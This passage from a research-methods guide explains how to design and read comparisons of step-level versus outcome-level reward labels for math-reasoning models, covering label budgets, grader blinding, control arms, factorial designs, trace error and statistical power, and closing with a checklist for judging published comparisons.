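Label budgets are harder to match because sets of labels can differ in size, cost and information content. Suppose every solution has eight steps and half of the solutions have no mistakes. In the other half, the first mistake is equally likely to be in any step. An annotator who stops at the first mistake labels an average of 6.25 steps per solution, with eight for a solution without mistakes and an average of 4.5 for a flawed one.

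Those marks contain 2.5 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Whether the solution has a mistake is one bit. Half the time there is one, and its position among eight steps is worth three more bits. A single label for the whole solution is one mark and one bit. To match one solution with step labels, a fair comparison would therefore need:

| Matched by | Solutions with a single label |
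|---|---|
| Number of marks | 6.25 |
| Information | 2.5 |
| A reader's time, without an answer key | about 1 |
| Cost, when a program checks the answer | practically unlimited |

Lightman and colleagues explain the third row. When a problem has no easily checked answer, a person has to look for the first mistake in a solution to decide whether it is correct. Process labels that stop at the first mistake therefore take people about as much work as outcome labels.

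No single experiment can satisfy every row of the table. A team can instead train reward models on several amounts of each kind of label and plot accuracy against the number of labels, their cost and the information they contain. Readers can then compare the kinds of label on whichever of these measures matters to them.

### Who can see the answer

The correct answer can influence a study even if nobody uses it as a training label. OpenAI's annotators saw it, a retry loop with oracle feedback depends on it, and researchers may use it to choose solutions or decide which version of a model to keep. A paper should state which of the people and programs involved had access to the answer, and when.

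Where possible, graders should mark steps without seeing the final answer. A study can show them the problem and then one step at a time, with each step marked before the next is shown. However, graders then can't use later steps, which helped GPRM to locate the first mistake. They could therefore make a second pass with the whole solution visible, if the study reports both sets of marks.

Hiding the answer also can't stop a capable grader from solving the problem itself, as many graders did in the tests by Sun and colleagues. To measure how much the answer still affects grading, researchers can give graders the same steps with the right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, and ask them to mark only the steps before the answer. The marks should be the same in all three versions. A verdict on the whole solution, as in Sun and colleagues' swapping experiment, would be harder to interpret.

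Human labels may get worse if annotators can't see the correct answer. For example, an annotator might make an arithmetic slip and mark a correct step as wrong. If a PRM trained on such labels performed badly, researchers couldn't tell whether step labels in general are less useful than expected or these particular labels were poor. To check, they could show the answer to a randomly chosen half of the annotators and test both groups on solutions with known flaws. OpenAI already had suitable material for this test in its 30 screening questions, on which annotators had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time to join the main phase.

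### Testing the grader

The test set for a grader should include flawed solutions with right answers, because VAIR showed that graders can do very well on other flawed solutions and still miss these. It should also include sound solutions, and the study should report error rates on flawed and sound solutions separately. If 3.5% of solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, a grader that approves all of them is 96.5% accurate. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had a similar problem when asking models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their answers. If answers change 5% of the time, always predicting "no" is 95% accurate, so they measured how much each model improved on a simple rule like this.

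With both error rates, researchers can correct a measured share of flawed solutions. If the grader misses a share *m* of flawed solutions and wrongly rejects a share *f* of sound ones, then

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

Suppose the grader misses 20% of flawed solutions (*m*) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones (*f*), and it reports flaws in 20% of one arm's solutions and 26% of the other's. The corrected shares are 14.3% and 22.9%, so the gap is 8.6 points instead of 6. Grading errors shrink the difference here, but only because the error rates are the same in both arms. If one arm writes longer solutions and the grader raises more false alarms on long ones, the errors could create a difference where none exists. Error rates measured on planted flaws also may not apply to natural mistakes.

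Graders also should not know which arm a solution came from. Researchers can shuffle the solutions from all arms together and remove obvious signs of their origin.

### Arms that should not help

A study of reinforcement learning needs an arm with an uninformative reward, because random rewards substantially raised a Qwen model's performance. To make a step reward uninformative, researchers can shuffle the reward model's scores among the steps of each solution. The scores keep the same average and range but no longer indicate which steps are good. If the shuffled scores help as much as the real ones, the benefit didn't come from identifying good steps.

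Singh and colleagues used a shuffled step reward in a check on stored solutions, which takes less compute than training. They compared the direction of the update that each reward would produce with the direction that should raise accuracy, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The part of the update specific to the step reward scored 0.84 with the real rewards and −0.01 with the shuffled ones. But when they trained with a high weight on the real step reward, accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO, so a reward that passes this check still has to be tested in training.

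They also used a random arm to test a method of choosing training problems. The method draws 24 candidates, predicts how likely the policy is to solve each one, and trains on eight, mostly those with a predicted chance closest to 50%. It raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. But it also uses up problems three times as fast as ordinary GRPO, which might have helped by itself. Picking eight of the 24 at random uses up problems just as fast, and it gave about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. The gains therefore came from the method's choice of problems.

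A control arm can show what caused a gain without showing that the gain is worth having. When Singh and colleagues doubled the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO, its score came within half a point of the selection method's on both models. If a study tunes the new method carefully but runs the old one with default settings, the measured gain may come from the tuning.

The prompting equivalent of a random reward is a filler instruction that demands similar work without the supposed benefit. To test "check each step", researchers could instruct the model in another arm to copy out each step a second time. The outputs in both arms would then have roughly the same length and layout, although the model might detect a mistake while copying. Wei and colleagues used an early, much shorter filler, a row of dots.

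It also helps to run the ordinary arm twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test like this, comparing two samples of the same model. There is no real difference between the samples, so if the test often shows one, its error bars are faulty. The paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If standard errors were half their proper size, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about a third of the time.

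### Testing two interventions together

When a method combines two interventions, a *factorial design* tests every combination of them. Suppose a prompt tells a model to check its steps, and the procedure also tells the model when its answer is wrong. These invented results are the share of right answers in each of the four arms:

| | No answer feedback | Answer feedback | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
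| No step checking | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Step checking | 62% | 73% | 11 points |
| Effect of step checking | 2 points | 3 points | |

A paper that compared only "both" with "neither" would report a gain of 13 points. If it described the method as step checking, readers would probably credit step checking with all 13. The four arms give a different picture:

step checking = (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 points

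answer feedback = (10 + 11) / 2 = 10.5 points

interaction = 3 − 2 = 1 point.

Answer feedback, a form of oracle feedback, accounts for about four fifths of the gain. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects of step checking. It is positive here because step checking helped slightly more when the model also had feedback. (Some textbooks divide this number by two.)

A one-point interaction is very hard to establish. Each main effect compares one half of the data with the other, but the interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice as large. Detecting a one-point interaction therefore takes 25 times as many problems as detecting a 2.5-point main effect. Most studies that report a small interaction have too little data to distinguish it from zero.

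Large interactions matter more, because some interventions work only in combination. If accuracy had been 60% in three arms and 64% with both interventions, the average effect of step checking would be two points, even though it adds nothing alone and four points with feedback. Papers should therefore report the accuracy of all four arms, not only the averages.

Each added intervention doubles the number of arms. Testing every combination of ODAR's four prompt instructions would take 16, which may be why ODAR removed them one at a time. If 16 arms are too many, a team can test the two instructions whose effects seem most likely to depend on each other and leave the others on throughout.

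A factorial design doesn't remove confounds within an intervention. If step checking doubles the length of the output, part of its 2.5-point gain may come from the extra length. Using the filler instruction in the two arms without step checking would control for length.

### Comparing trace error when accuracy differs

Because trace error covers only right answers, an arm that solves more problems is judged on a different set. Here are invented results for two arms that each attempt the same 1,000 problems:

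| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | 540 | 700 |
| Right answer, flawed steps | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong answer, sound steps | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, flawed steps | 400 | 200 |
| Trace error | 10% | 12.5% |

Arm B looks worse on trace error, but it produced 160 more sound solutions with right answers. Separating the problems by who solved them explains why:

| Problems | Flawed right answers, arm A | Flawed right answers, arm B |
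|---|---|---|
| 600 that both arms solved | 60 (10%) | 45 (7.5%) |
| 200 that only arm B solved | – | 55 (27.5%) |

B made fewer mistakes than A on the problems that both arms solved. B also solved 200 problems that A got wrong. These problems were probably harder, and more than a quarter of B's solutions to them were flawed. Those solutions raise B's trace error, while A's failures on the same problems don't count in A's.

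A study should report the four counts for every arm so that readers can calculate the measures they need. The fairest single measure is usually the share of *all* problems with a right answer and sound steps, which is 54% for A and 70% for B. Trace error on the shared problems is a useful second measure, but it doesn't measure performance on harder problems, and it depends partly on which problems each arm happened to solve on that attempt.

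B's overall trace error of 12.5% is also meaningful. If a teacher used a program to discard wrong answers, 12.5% of the solutions she handed out would be flawed with B, compared with 10% with A. But this difference describes only the solutions that pass the filter, so it doesn't show that B reasons worse.

Uesato and colleagues measured trace error on solutions with correct answers, and these solutions could also come from different problems for each model. This hardly matters for their main comparison, because the two policies had almost the same accuracy. It could matter more when they compare policies with and without a reward model, because the reward model raised accuracy.

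### How many problems

The 2.5-point gap on the 600 shared problems might be due to chance. It is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two arms as independent, and researchers conventionally ask for about two.

Before running a study, researchers can calculate how many problems they need. The usual standard is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. These two choices contribute the numbers 0.84 and 1.96. If the arms answer different problems, with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a true difference of *δ*, then each arm needs

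*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*².

For a difference of 2.5 points near 65% accuracy, this is 7.84 × 0.455 / 0.025², or about 5,700 problems per arm.

If both arms answer the *same* problems, only the problems on which they disagree say anything about the difference. Let *d* be the share of problems that exactly one arm gets right. Then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

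If the two arms disagree on 10% of problems, about 1,250 problems are enough. Arm B alone would succeed on about 78 of them, and arm A alone on about 47. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is too uneven to be chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software tool that includes this test.

An estimate of 10% disagreement may be too low when a model answers each problem once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is accuracy. At 65% accuracy, the models would disagree on about 23% of problems, and the study would need about 2,850 problems. Disagreement was similar in the experiment with valid and invalid worked examples, at 196 of 800 problems. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so one answer to each may not be enough to detect a 2.5-point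 effect, even in a paired comparison.

Sampling several answers to each problem helps, because much of the disagreement is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of noise. If each arm answers every problem *K* times,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) / *δ*².

Here *ω*² measures how much the real difference between the arms varies from problem to problem, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much each arm's answers to the same problem vary. Sampling more answers per problem reduces the last two terms but not *ω*². In Miller's example with 198 problems, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

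The calculation should treat each problem as the unit. Repeated answers to one problem don't count as extra problems, and neither do the steps of one solution, which tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make standard errors more than three times too small.

Very small tests can detect only large effects. If each arm answers every problem once, the difference can be significant at the 5% level only if one arm solves at least six more problems than the other. The lead must be larger if the trailing arm solves any problem that the leading arm misses. On the 30 problems of AIME, a lead of six is 20 percentage points. On Sun's 21 research proofs, one checker would have had to judge at least six more proofs correctly than another, but the largest gain from checking in small pieces was about three proofs.

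Error bars also depend on what the researchers want to know. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A claim that step labels help with mathematics concerns the wider population, so its error bars should account for variation from the choice of questions as well as random variation in the models' answers.

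### How many runs

Researchers need runs with several seeds, not just more test problems, to show whether a training method works reliably, because each seed produces a different model. Singh and colleagues' method of choosing problems gained an average of 1.7 points over 54 seeds on one model, but it was ahead in only 42 of them. A team with one run per arm would have had about a 22% chance of finding no gain. Palandye and colleagues' comparison of five rewards has this weakness. Using the same seeds in both arms lets researchers compare the runs in pairs, as Singh and colleagues did.

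Scores also depend on the random seed used when a finished model answers the test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME and AMC. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation much above nine points. But even nine points is larger than most of the effects that people study. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that several reported gains from reinforcement learning fell within the starting model's ordinary variation.

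They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can produce different results, which is a reason to use more than five.

With enough runs, a study can also show that an intervention makes no important difference. Researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say two points, and then show that the whole plausible range is within two points of zero in either direction. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference that matters. In one of Singh and colleagues' comparisons, a cheaper step reward trailed by 1.1 points, with a plausible range from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. The difference wasn't significant, but the range was too wide to call the methods equivalent by the two-point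 standard.

Researchers should name their main comparison before they see the results. Nath and colleagues tried four versions of their step labels and reported the best. The more versions a team tries, the better the best one will look by chance. When Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible comparisons among nine models on a test of 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't compare the models question by question, which would have been a more sensitive test. Publishing each model's result on every problem lets others make that comparison.

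### A checklist for reading a published comparison

- What differs between the arms besides the label, reward or instruction that the title names?
- Did both arms start from the same model and use the same problems?
- Do they have equal numbers of updates, tokens, hours or labels, and would another choice reverse the result?
- Who or what had access to the true answer, including during data selection and retries?
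- Did anyone grade the steps, and did the grader know the answer or which arm it was grading?
- How often does that grader accept flawed solutions with right answers, and how often does it reject sound ones?
- Is there an arm with a random reward or a filler prompt, and did the team tune the baseline?
- If the method combines several interventions, are there results for each one alone?
- Does the paper give all four counts of right and wrong answers with sound and flawed steps?
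- How many problems and training runs are there, and is the claimed effect larger than the difference between two runs of the same arm?
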